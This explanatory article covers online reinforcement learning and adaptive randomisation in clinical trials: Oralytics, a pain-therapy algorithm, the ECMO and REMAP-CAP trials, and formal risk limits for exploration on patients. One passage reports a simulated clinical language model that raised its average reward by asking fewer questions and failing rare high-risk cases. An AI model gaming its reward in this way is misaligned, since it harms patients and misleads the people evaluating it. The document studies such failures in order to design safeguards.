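Here $f(s)$ describes the situation, including the time of day, recent brushing, how many messages the person has had lately and whether they opened the app the day before. The weights $\beta$ convert this description into the expected benefit of a message. Oralytics used a smoother version of the formula, which makes the algorithm's behaviour easier to replicate. Its reward was based on brushing quality, adjusted for a message's effect on later behaviour, since people who get too many messages may stop reading them.

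Every Sunday the algorithm updated $\beta$ using data from everyone in the trial. Learning a separate $\beta$ for each person would have been more personalized but slower. Trella and colleagues later simulated both approaches and found almost no practical difference, with brushing averaging 69.7 seconds under pooled learning and 69.4 seconds under separate learning.

Most of the safeguards were meant to keep the system predictable. The investigators registered the learning procedure in advance and didn't alter it during the trial, so the policy changed only according to a fixed rule. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that ten people tested a pilot version first. Trella and colleagues also prepared automatic fallbacks, which they needed when the service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and again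 in January 2024, affecting 24. Each time, the phones continued with the last schedule they had received. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent messages at random with a probability of 50%. That is harmless for toothbrushing, but a vasopressor pump that lost its connection couldn't safely choose doses at random.

An engineering fault made seven people's data unusable, leaving 72 for analysis. To check whether the algorithm had learned real effects or was picking up noise, Trella and colleagues used a method from *Did we personalize?* (2023). They reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where messages had no effect in a given situation, then checked whether the real algorithm's estimates stood out from the simulated ones. In some situations they did. The algorithm had learned that messages helped in the evening when someone had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received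 few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that messages didn't help in the morning when someone was already brushing for about 100 seconds and using the app. In a third situation, the estimates seemed to show a growing benefit, but the simulations produced similar patterns by chance.

The trial doesn't show that Oralytics improves dental health. Everyone in it received the system, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) confirms, so there was no comparison group. A randomised trial that should help show whether it works has a planned enrolment of 230 and is scheduled to run from January 2026 to September 2027, according to Tundra Space's registry listing, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

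Other recent trials also concern everyday behaviour. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a bandit that chooses phone notifications to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial, ADAPT, in 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, about 75 of whom would get activity suggestions from a learning algorithm over roughly 36 weeks. In the first week, before learning begins, the system would send suggestions at random with a probability of 50%. These patients have had serious heart problems, but the algorithm would decide only whether to send a suggestion.

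### Learning how much therapy to give

A trial in chronic back pain gave an algorithm more responsibility by letting it reduce the care patients received. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to cope with pain, but therapists are scarce. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for a system that would learn which patients could manage with less of a therapist's time. Patients reported their step counts and symptoms in short daily automated calls. Each week the algorithm recommended a full telephone session, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist.

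The planned algorithm, LinUCB, explores differently from Thompson sampling. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimate and picks the option with the highest total. Pessimistic algorithms used in offline learning subtract such a margin, so they avoid a dose with only five records. LinUCB favors that dose because trying it would provide the most information.

The protocol limited this exploration. Every patient began with a full session, and a panel of experts could restrict the algorithm's choices. One rule they considered would prescribe two full sessions for anyone whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row.

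The trial randomised 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to the algorithm or to ten standard 45-minute sessions, in a ratio of 1.4 to 1. In the 2022 results, whose abstract Neuroscience News reprints, disability scores on a 24-point scale were 0.72 points better with the algorithm after three months (95% interval from 2.06 better to 0.62 worse). This met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard therapy. After six months, 37% of patients in the algorithm group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% in standard therapy. The algorithm group used less than half as much therapist time. Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022) adds that 82% of the algorithm group completed every weekly session, compared with 57% in standard therapy.

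This is the strongest result for online learning described here, because it comes from a randomised comparison and measures something patients care about. But the comparison tested the whole program, so patients may have done well because recorded messages were convenient or because someone checked on them daily. A fixed rule for shortening sessions might also have worked equally well. Piette and colleagues planned to compare patients who enrolled early with those who enrolled later, when the algorithm had more experience, which would give better evidence of whether the learning itself helped.

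### The newborn ECMO trials

In serious illness, the closest thing to an algorithm that learns on patients is *response-adaptive randomisation*. A computer assigns treatments at random, but it gives patients a higher chance of receiving the treatments that have done better so far.

The most famous early case involved newborn babies with severe lung failure. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, giving the lungs time to recover. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan believed ECMO saved lives and were reluctant to assign half the babies in a trial to conventional ventilation, so they used a "play-the-winner" rule. They published the result in 1985.

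The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. Investigators draw a ball to choose each baby's treatment, then put it back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

| Baby | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Result | Urn afterwards (ECMO : conventional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
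| 1 | 1/2 | ECMO | Survived | 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Conventional | Died | 3 : 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | ECMO | Survived | 4 : 1 |
| 4 | 4/5 | ECMO | Survived | 5 : 1 |

All the later babies also received ECMO. In total, all 11 babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional care died.

The rule worked as its designers intended, since only one baby got the treatment that appeared worse, but that also meant the trial convinced few sceptics. Based on past cases, the investigators had chosen babies they thought had at least an 80% risk of death. If the true risk with conventional care was only 40%, one death would still have been unsurprising. And if exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the treatment, choosing one baby at random for conventional care would have had a 1 in 12 chance of picking that baby.

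In 1989 O'Rourke and colleagues reported a second ECMO trial, from Boston. They randomised babies equally until four had died in one group, then gave everyone the other treatment. Four of ten babies died with conventional care and none of nine with ECMO. In the next phase, 19 of 20 babies survived with ECMO. This was better evidence than the first trial, but only ten babies received conventional care, and six of them survived although doctors had expected most to die. If four of the 19 randomised babies would have died whichever treatment they received, random assignment would have put all four in the conventional group about 5% of the time.

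The Michigan trial had protected nearly all its own patients but left doctors uncertain whether ECMO would be better for later ones. British investigators then ran an ordinary trial, published in 1996, that gave each baby an equal chance of either treatment. Of 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The difference was so large that the monitoring committee advised the investigators to stop recruiting early. The trial settled the question for most doctors. But if the babies in the conventional group had died at the same rate as those in the ECMO group, about 24 more of them would have lived.

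### Adapting treatment in intensive care

Modern trials keep more patients in each group before they let the odds move far. Suppose a trial compares treatments A and B in batches of 100 patients. After each batch, the investigators calculate the probability $p_B$ that B has the higher survival rate, starting with no preference between the two. They then set B's share of the next batch:

$$\text{share of B} = \frac{\sqrt{p_B}}{\sqrt{p_A} + \sqrt{p_B}}, \qquad p_A = 1 - p_B$$

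| Batch | Patients given A and B | Survivors with A | Survivors with B | $p_B$ on all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 30 | 35 | 85% |
| 2 | 70 on B, 30 on A | 16 | 50 | 97% |
| 3 | 85 on B, 15 on A | | | |

Thompson sampling would have given B to 85% of the patients in the second batch. Taking square roots slows the shift toward B, so only 70% receive it. If the trial requires a 99% probability before declaring a winner, it continues after the second batch.

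REMAP-CAP, a trial in intensive care patients with severe pneumonia, is the closest high-stakes precedent for an algorithm that learns on patients. *The Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP) study* (Angus, Berry and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that can run indefinitely while treatments enter and leave. The trial groups treatments into "domains", such as antibiotics and steroids, and randomises each patient within every domain that applies. The initial options made 240 possible combinations. By early 2024 the trial had recruited more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*.

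The trial starts with balanced odds. At planned analyses, a statistical model estimates how likely each treatment is to be best, and the odds change accordingly. They can differ between types of patient, so a steroid that seems to help only patients in shock becomes more common only for them. Before the trial began, the investigators used simulations to set the thresholds for a conclusion:

- A treatment is superior if the probability that it lowers mortality exceeds 99%.
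- It is inferior if the probability that it is superior falls below 1%.
- Two treatments are equivalent if there is more than a 90% probability that the odds ratio for death lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

The computer applies these rules automatically, but an independent monitoring board can override them. Hospitals offer only treatments their doctors are uncertain about, and patients aren't assigned a drug that is unsafe for them.

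*Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Derde, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports one completed comparison of these drugs, which all dampen the immune response. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 21, that a patient was alive without machines or drugs supporting the lungs or circulation. Patients who died in hospital were scored −1.

| | Tocilizumab | Sarilumab | Anakinra | No immune drug |
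|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 972 | 485 | 378 | 418 |
| Median days without organ support | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Died in hospital | 33.6% | 32.7% | 39.7% | 36.9% |
| Adjusted odds ratio for a better outcome | 1.46 | 1.50 | 0.99 | Reference |
| 95% interval for the odds ratio | 1.13 to 1.87 | 1.13 to 2.00 | 0.74 to 1.35 | Reference |
| Probability of being better than no immune drug | 99.8% | 99.8% | 46.6% | Reference |

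The comparison began in March 2020. In November, tocilizumab passed the threshold for superiority, and the investigators stopped assigning patients to the group that received no immune drug. The other arms continued until April 2021, when an analysis found tocilizumab and sarilumab equivalent and anakinra inferior to them. Some patients therefore still received anakinra after the trial had shown that tocilizumab worked, and their outcomes helped establish that anakinra was no better than no immune drug.

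A conclusion that meets a threshold can also change as more data arrive. The probability that tocilizumab and sarilumab were equivalent was above 90% at the planned analysis but fell to 84.9% with the complete data, because sarilumab had begun to look slightly better.

Derde and colleagues write that the odds of being assigned each treatment could adapt to results. But those odds also depended on which drugs each hospital had, so the unequal group sizes don't show how much the results changed the odds. An earlier report compared 353 patients on tocilizumab with 402 who got no immune drug, according to *Interleukin-6 Receptor Antagonists in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19*, a summary from SPS, a British pharmacy service. Because these groups were similar in size, patients in this comparison probably gained more from closing the inferior arm than from any gradual shift in the odds.

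### Do adaptive odds help the people in the trial?

Angus and colleagues argue that patients are, on average, safer inside such a trial than outside it. If doctors outside the trial divide patients evenly between two treatments, while the trial assigns a growing share to the better one, the trial's patients do better. In the example with batches of 100, the second and third batches would include 155 patients on B instead of 100. If B saves ten more patients in every 100, five or six more patients would survive.

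Not everyone accepts the argument. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* calls the method one of the most controversial features of adaptive trials. RECOVERY, the large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, kept the odds of being assigned to each treatment fixed.

One objection is that unequal groups waste information, because the uncertainty in a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. With 85 patients on B and 15 on A, investigators need about twice as many patients to measure the difference as precisely as they would with equal groups. A trial that takes longer to reach an answer may protect its own participants while patients elsewhere continue to receive the worse treatment, as happened after the first ECMO trial.

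This objection is strongest when there are only two treatments. With four, moving patients away from poor treatments leaves more for comparing the good ones. Suppose a trial has 400 patients and investigators drop the two worst treatments halfway through. The remaining two end up with 150 patients each instead of 100, which would take 600 patients if the groups stayed equal throughout. But investigators can drop treatments at set points without changing the odds of assignment in between, so this example supports dropping poor treatments more clearly than it supports adaptive odds.

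Changes over time can also bias the result. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, but general care improves, so survival is 60% among the first 100 patients and 80% among the next 100. The first 100 are split equally. B looks better early on by chance, so 80 of the next 100 get B. Because a larger share of B's patients arrived after care improved, 94 of its 130 patients survive on average (72%), compared with 46 of the 70 on A (66%).

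This is confounding, but it is easier to deal with than confounding in hospital records because investigators know when each patient enrolled and what the assignment odds were, so they can compare patients from the same period. REMAP-CAP's original model adjusts for 13-week blocks, and its COVID-19 analysis used two-week blocks because care was changing fast. Derde and colleagues consider their adjusted estimates robust but advise caution with the raw death rates, since patients without an immune drug all enrolled before the end of November 2020. The adjustment works less well if a treatment's benefit changes over time, for instance because a new variant responds differently.

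Slow outcomes limit how much adaptive randomisation can benefit a trial's participants. If a trial enrols 20 patients a week and judges treatments by survival at 90 days, about 257 patients will have entered before the investigators know the first patient's result, so adjusting the odds of receiving each treatment can't help any of them. REMAP-CAP partly avoided this delay during the pandemic by switching to a 21-day outcome and allowing updates to the odds as often as every week.

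If the evidence is strong enough to give 85% of patients treatment B, giving anyone A may seem unethical. Supporters can answer that early leads often disappear, which is why trials set thresholds before seeing results. In REMAP-CAP, neither the doctors nor the steering committee could see the current odds, so they couldn't act on a lead that might be due to chance. A fixed-odds trial has the same ethical problem, since it keeps giving half its patients the treatment that is doing worse so far.

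### From one choice per patient to twenty

Gazi and colleagues distinguish between using an algorithm to run an experiment and using it as part of the treatment. When REMAP-CAP finishes a comparison, doctors have a conclusion, such as that tocilizumab works, and no longer need the algorithm. Oralytics would keep choosing messages for as long as people used it. A learning policy for sepsis would be more like Oralytics, but with stakes closer to those in REMAP-CAP.

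| | Oralytics | Pain trial | REMAP-CAP immune drugs | A learning sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per patient | 140 | About 9 | 1 | About 20 |
| Options at each choice | 2 | 3 | Up to 5 | 25 |
| Feedback used for learning | Next brushing | Daily reports | Up to 21 days | Days to months |
| Worst likely result of a poor choice | An annoying message | Too little therapy | Death | Death or loss of a limb |

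Oralytics made about 10,000 decisions for the 72 people analysed, each with its own brushing result. REMAP-CAP needed over 2,000 critically ill patients to compare a few drugs at a single decision. Patients could enter several treatment domains, but no one had to work out which of 20 successive doses had led to a death.

REMAP-CAP was also restricted to treatments that the participating doctors considered reasonable. A sepsis policy that chose a new dose every four hours could produce sequences of doses that no doctor had considered, and a monitoring board that meets every few weeks couldn't review each sequence before the patient received it.

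An adaptive trial could avoid some of these problems by comparing whole policies. Investigators might randomise patients between usual care and two fixed sepsis policies, then adjust the probability of assignment to each as results arrived. They would make one choice per patient, as in REMAP-CAP, and doctors could examine both policies beforehand. Investigators would learn which policy was best, but neither sepsis policy would improve during the trial.

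## What risk limits could make learning on patients acceptable?

To improve during use, a sepsis policy would have to explore, and the simplest way is to choose a dose at random now and then. Suppose an algorithm usually gives the dose with the best estimate, but at each decision has a 1% chance of choosing at random among the 25 actions. Over 18 decisions, or three days, the chance that a patient gets at least one random treatment is

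$$1-(1-0.01)^{18} \approx 16.5\%$$

That is about 165 of every 1,000 patients. A fifth of the 25 actions use the highest level of vasopressor, so about 35 of the 1,000 would get that level by chance, whether or not their blood pressure was low.

The algorithm would learn very little from putting these patients at risk. The 1,000 patients would receive about 180 random treatments in total. If the algorithm sorts patients into 750 states, as the AI Clinician did, there are 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, so it would try only about one in 100 of them. Exploring less often would protect more patients but slow learning further. A useful limit has to control both how often the algorithm explores and how much harm exploration can do.

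### What each kind of limit permits

Suppose investigators measure harm as hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Of 50 patients treated by an exploring policy, one has 50 such hours and the other 49 have none.

The most common formal limit applies to average harm. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

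$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the harm at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. OGSRL's medical constraints have this form. If the limit is one hour per patient, the earlier example satisfies it, because the average is exactly one hour. An average limit on deaths can likewise permit a rare death if enough other patients do well.

Algorithms often enforce a limit on average harm by multiplying harm by a weight and subtracting the result from the reward. The weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Until the weight settles, the policy can exceed the limit while treating real patients. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) points out that training on records doesn't supply a suitable starting weight. Errors in the harm estimates learned from records can also make the algorithm explore little or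 not at all.

A second option is to limit the probability of serious harm:

$$P_\pi(C > h) \le \delta$$

where $C$ is a patient's total harm. If at most 2% of patients may have more than four hours of low pressure, the example passes again. This limit ignores how far a patient goes past the threshold, so five hours and 50 hours count the same.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average harm among the worst-affected patients. For the worst share $\alpha$, the limit is

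$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_u \left\{u + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-u,\,0)\right]\right\} \le d$$

In the example, the worst 10% are five patients with an average of ten hours, so a limit of five hours would rule the policy out. But the average can still meet a limit when one outcome is very bad and the other four are mild. The measure is also hard to estimate, because the worst 1% of 400 patients is only four people.

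None of these formulas compares the policy with what doctors would have achieved. An exploration budget does:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{b}-V^{\pi_k}\right) \le B$$

$V^b$ is the value of the baseline policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of the policy used on patient $k$. A budget of five expected deaths over 1,000 patients would allow the algorithm to lower everyone's chance of survival by half a percentage point, or to lower ten patients' chances by 50 points each and leave the other 990 patients' chances unchanged.

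Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, prevent this by applying the limit to each patient:

$$P\left(V^{\pi_k} \ge V^b - \kappa \text{ for every } k\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Their algorithm mixes the baseline policy with an exploring one, and uses more of the exploring policy only when a cautious estimate of the mixture's value stays above the floor. That value is an average over everything that might happen to the patient, so a policy could stay above the floor while doing much worse in a rare course of the illness, if it did slightly better in the common one.

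An average score can hide failures in rare, high-risk cases. In simulations, Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a language model to gather information and then make decisions, including about dose. When they rewarded only the final result, the average score often rose while the model asked fewer questions and failed in those cases. Their diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

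### Harms the algorithm must not trade

Designers can also subtract points for harm, but the algorithm may still favor treatments that cause the harm if they gain enough points elsewhere. Suppose each survivor adds 100 points and each amputation loses 20. A policy that appears to save one more life per 100 patients while causing four more amputations scores 20 points higher. Some people might accept that exchange, but if the apparent survival benefit comes from confounding in the records, the policy would cause the extra amputations without saving more lives.

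*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes an ordinary learning algorithm that chose how much insulin to give before meals in a diabetes simulator. Although its reward penalized low blood sugar, the algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common.

Some treatments therefore need an absolute exclusion. If $F(s)$ is the list of forbidden treatments in state $s$, the rule is $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$ for every $a$ in $F(s)$, whatever reward the algorithm expects. For a drug infusion, the software can also cap the dose and the change in dose:

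$$x_t \le x_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |x_t - x_{t-1}| \le \Delta$$

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) show why the second cap matters. They trained a policy on MIMIC-III and looked for sudden jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose level, which had a median of 0.786 µg/kg/min. For our 70-kilogram patient, that is a change of 55 micrograms a minute in one step. A sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse.

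| | Patients with such a jump (of 2,160) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Learned policy with a penalty | 170 (7.9%) | 8.07 |

For the last row, Jia and colleagues gave the algorithm the change in dose as an input and added a penalty for changes above 0.75. Jumps became much rarer but were still three times as common as under clinicians. The penalty also didn't apply to a nearly identical jump, from the lowest nonzero dose level (median 0.04) to the highest, because that change was only 0.746. The safer policy lost about three-quarters of its estimated advantage over clinicians, though that estimate came from off-policy evaluation and the advantage may not have been real.

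A hard cap on each dose increase would have prevented every jump above the limit, but it can also do harm, because some of the 57 patients whose clinicians made the jump may have needed it. The cap should therefore apply to the algorithm but not to the doctor. An algorithm could still reach a dangerous dose through a series of permitted increases, so the total dose needs its own cap. Exclusions protect patients only from harms that someone thought to list.

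### A budget for each patient

Xu, Ma and colleagues designed an algorithm that explores on every patient it can, but stops when that patient's share of the risk runs out. They first called the work "Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning", and the 2023 conference version is Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The limit is

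$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\max\left\{V^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau)-Q^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau,a_\tau),\,0\right\} \le \eta$$

for every patient and every step $t$. Here $\bar\pi$ is a conservative policy based on all the data so far, and $\eta$ is the patient's exploration budget. Each term is the expected loss from giving treatment $a_\tau$ now instead of following $\bar\pi$. Because of the maximum, a good choice at hour 12 can't cancel a bad one at hour 4.

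The algorithm works as follows:

1. It uses the data so far to build two policies: a conservative one, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each treatment's estimate, and an optimistic one, which adds a margin as LinUCB does.
2. It starts treating the patient with the optimistic policy.
3. After each choice, it adds a cautious estimate of the loss to the patient's running total.
4. When the total passes $\eta/2$, it switches to the conservative policy for the rest of the stay.

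Suppose the budget is a loss of four percentage points in a patient's chance of survival. The first exploratory dose might lower that chance by one point and the second by 1.5. The total loss is then 2.5 points, more than half the budget, so exploration stops. Xu and colleagues assume that no single treatment can lower the chance of survival by more than $\eta/2$, or two points here. The total loss was at most two points before the last exploratory dose, so it is at most four afterwards.

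If the algorithm always began exploring when a patient arrived, it would learn only about early decisions. It therefore records the state in which it had to stop, waits for a later patient to reach that state, and resumes exploring there. Joining these pieces gives it the same information as exploring throughout one patient's stay.

Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm never exceeds any patient's budget. But the proof's assumptions are hard to accept in intensive care. One is that a patient can get from any state to any other fairly quickly under every policy, which is false once a patient has died or has permanent organ damage. Another is that no single treatment is very harmful. That is much of what a risk limit is supposed to ensure, so doctors would have to remove dangerous treatments from the list before the algorithm started.

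The budget also measures losses against the learned conservative policy, which may be worse than ordinary care when there is little data. A hospital would need a separate limit on how much worse the learning system can perform than its doctors.

The margins for uncertainty are also very wide. With 750 states, 20 decisions, 95% confidence and a budget of ten percentage points, the published formula would allow a patient a second exploratory dose only after more than 200 billion records of the conservative treatment in the patient's current state.

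Xu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on the AI Clinician's model of sepsis, with 500 past cases to start from and 50,000 new simulated patients. The method learned about as fast as an unrestricted algorithm and broke the limit much less often. But it stayed within the limit only "most of the time", which suggests that some of the proof's conditions didn't hold in the simulation. The 50,000 simulated patients are nearly four times as many as REMAP-CAP had recruited by early 2024.

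In a second simulation, of HIV treatment, the budgeted method achieved at best about 2% more return than conservative Q-learning, and with one of the three budgets it achieved slightly less. Even safe exploration may add little if the cautious policy is already good.

### Checking each update before it reaches patients

Thomas and colleagues take a different approach, which tests a new policy before anyone uses it. They call such methods *Seldonian algorithms*, after a fictional character. The algorithm has to satisfy

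$$P\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures harm. In the insulin example, $g$ is the increase in low blood sugar compared with the current policy.

The Seldonian algorithm divides the data in two. It uses one part to pick a promising policy and the other to calculate a cautious bound on that policy's harm. If the bound is acceptable, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and patients stay on their current treatment. In 200 simulated trials, it never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data.

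The option of returning no update would be valuable in a hospital, because a learning system should not have to produce one every week. But repeating a test with a 5% error rate raises the chance that a harmful update will pass. If 20 successive candidates were all harmful and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. To keep the overall risk within 5%, the designers would have to divide the 5% among all the planned updates.

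The test also depends on the quality of its data. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) applies Seldonian limits to sepsis records and warns that hidden confounding can bias the model's estimates. A harmful policy could then pass the test, however small $\delta$ was. Data from the algorithm's own recorded choices would avoid much of this problem if doctors seldom overrode them.

Recent systems combine a policy learned from records with safety checks during use. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system that learns its initial policy from records using batch-constrained Q-learning. Five neural networks then score each treatment. If their scores differ too much, the system refers the case to an expert, and a fixed set of rules blocks treatments that are unsafe given the patient's vital signs or other drugs. The system has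 been tested only on synthetic patients. It learns partly from experts' answers, which reduces exploration on patients somewhat, but those answers are predictions of what would happen. Five networks trained on the same biased records can also all score the same wrong dose highly.

*Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, by Cai, Zhang and Wang, separates the two jobs more fully. One program, the learner, explores for reward, and a separate guardian changes any action that would break the rules. This work is not specific to medicine, but the separation would suit a hospital because engineers could check the guardian without understanding the learner.

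A system that starts from a policy learned offline is still subject to all of these limits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a policy must meet the safety requirements for online control once it collects new data. Gazi and colleagues find little systematic understanding of how the transition from offline to online learning works when new patients differ from those in the records. The system may be too cautious to learn, or may explore dangerously where the records contain little data.

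### Limits that dose-finding trials already use

Cancer researchers have experimented on patients under numerical risk limits for decades. They usually use early trials of a cancer drug to find the *maximum tolerated dose*, the dose at which a target share of patients, often 20 to 35%, have severe side effects. In the *continual reassessment method*, researchers use a statistical model to estimate the risk at every dose, and they update the model after each small group of patients. The next group gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

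Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, describe a leukaemia trial with five possible doses and a target of 33%. Its model was

$$P(\text{severe side effect at dose } i) = \frac{e^{3+\beta d_i}}{1+e^{3+\beta d_i}}$$

The investigators set the numbers $d_i$ so that $\beta = 1$ reproduced their initial guesses, which came from experience with a similar drug in China. They gave $\beta$ an exponential prior distribution with a mean of 1. The first three patients received the lowest dose, 0.5 mg/m² a day, and none had a severe side effect. Updating the model with that result gives these figures for the three highest doses:

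| Dose (mg/m² a day) | Initial guess of the risk | Estimated risk after three patients | Probability that the dose is above the tolerated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 33% | 19% | 25.3% |
| 6 | 50% | 28% | 40% |

The estimated risk at 6 mg was closest to 33%, so the model recommended a twelvefold dose increase based on data from three patients. The investigators refused and gave 3 mg. One of the next three patients had a severe side effect. The trial later settled on 5 mg, a dose at which four of 12 patients had a severe side effect, and the estimated risk at 6 mg rose to 53%.

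*Escalation with overdose control* builds some of that caution into the rule. It limits the figure in the last column:

$$P(\text{dose} > \text{maximum tolerated dose} \mid \text{data}) \le \alpha$$

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, explain that $\alpha = 0.25$ treats an overdose as three times as bad as an equally large underdose. With that limit, the leukaemia model would have excluded 6 mg and, narrowly, 5 mg, leaving the 3 mg the investigators chose. Across a trial, the rule keeps the expected share of patients who get too high a dose at or below $\alpha$, according to *GUIP1*. Some trials raise $\alpha$ gradually as evidence accumulates, but that can lead to a higher dose immediately after a severe side effect. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander prevent this by raising $\alpha$ only after a patient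 has had no such effect.

Many trials add simpler rules, such as never skipping an untested dose. Some also have stopping rules set in advance. *A phase I study of docetaxel plus synthetic lycopene* describes a prostate cancer trial that would have ended if there was more than an 85% probability that the lowest dose caused severe side effects in over 20% of patients.

These methods are starting to be used in acute care. *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* is the protocol for a trial that uses continual reassessment to find a dose of esmolol, a heart drug, with low blood pressure as the main danger. The trial begins with a run-in group of three patients and avoids skipping dose levels.

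A sepsis policy is harder to limit in this way. The cancer model assumes that risk rises steadily with dose, but too little vasopressor is also dangerous. The model also estimates the risk of one planned dose, while a sepsis policy might choose 20 doses in a row. And a dose-finding trial measures side effects, so it can't show whether the treatment saves lives.

### What learning costs in lives

To compare death rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power, a trial needs about

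$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. For a fall in mortality from 30% to 28%, this is about 8,100. But investigators run the trial because they don't know whether the policy helps. If it is really two percentage points worse than usual care, treating 8,100 people with it costs about 160 lives.

Smaller effects are more expensive to study:

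| Difference the trial is designed to detect | Patients per group | Extra deaths if the policy is worse by that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,000 | 80 |
| 2 points | 8,100 | 160 |
| 1 point | 32,600 | 330 |

Halving the difference in death rates between two policies halves the extra risk to each patient, but detecting the smaller difference requires four times as many patients, so total extra deaths double. An algorithm that keeps refining a policy for small gains could therefore cause more deaths than one that tests a single large change.

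Investigators can reduce the harm by checking the results early. Suppose they check halfway, with 4,050 patients per group, and stop if the new policy's death rate is at least one percentage point higher. If the policy is truly two points worse, they will stop about 83% of the time, and the expected number of extra deaths falls from about 160 to 94. If it is two points better, they will stop by mistake in about one in 700 trials.

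Early checks help most when the harm is large. A policy that raised mortality by five percentage points would cause about 400 extra deaths over the full trial. A check after 1,000 patients per group that stopped the trial if mortality was at least three points higher under the policy would do so 83% of the time, after about 50 extra deaths.

The rule for declaring success early should be much stricter, because each extra look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for benefit. With one look halfway through the trial, the widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires a p-value below about 0.005 at that point and 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

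These limits all protect patients less well when outcomes take a long time to measure. If 100 patients a week join the new policy's group and the trial counts deaths at 90 days, nearly 1,300 more will have joined before the results for the first half are complete. If the new policy's death rate is two percentage points higher, the delay will lead to about 26 additional deaths.

Tighter limits protect the patients in a trial but make the trial slower. Suppose only 10% of patients get the new policy. To measure the difference as precisely as a trial that splits 16,200 patients evenly, this trial would need 45,000 patients, with 4,500 on the policy and 40,500 on usual care. If the policy raised mortality by two percentage points, it would cause 90 extra deaths instead of 160. If the policy was better than usual care, patients would wait nearly three times as long for it.

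A strict limit on expected extra deaths can make it impossible to learn whether a policy is worse. If investigators will accept at most 20 such deaths from a policy that might raise mortality by two percentage points, only 1,000 patients can receive it. Even with a huge comparison group, that is too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about four points.

The theory of conservative exploration has the same trade-off. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with using the best policy from the start. In Xu and colleagues' guarantee, halving each patient's budget doubles the part of the regret bound due to the budget. In Li and colleagues' guarantee, halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the part due to that limit, although this part hardly grows as more patients arrive.

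One way to use a budget better is to test fewer policies. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains several candidate policies on past data and gives most of the limited online testing to those likely to be best after further learning. The method is not clinical, but a hospital could similarly discard weak candidates before they used any of its budget.

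### A staged scheme

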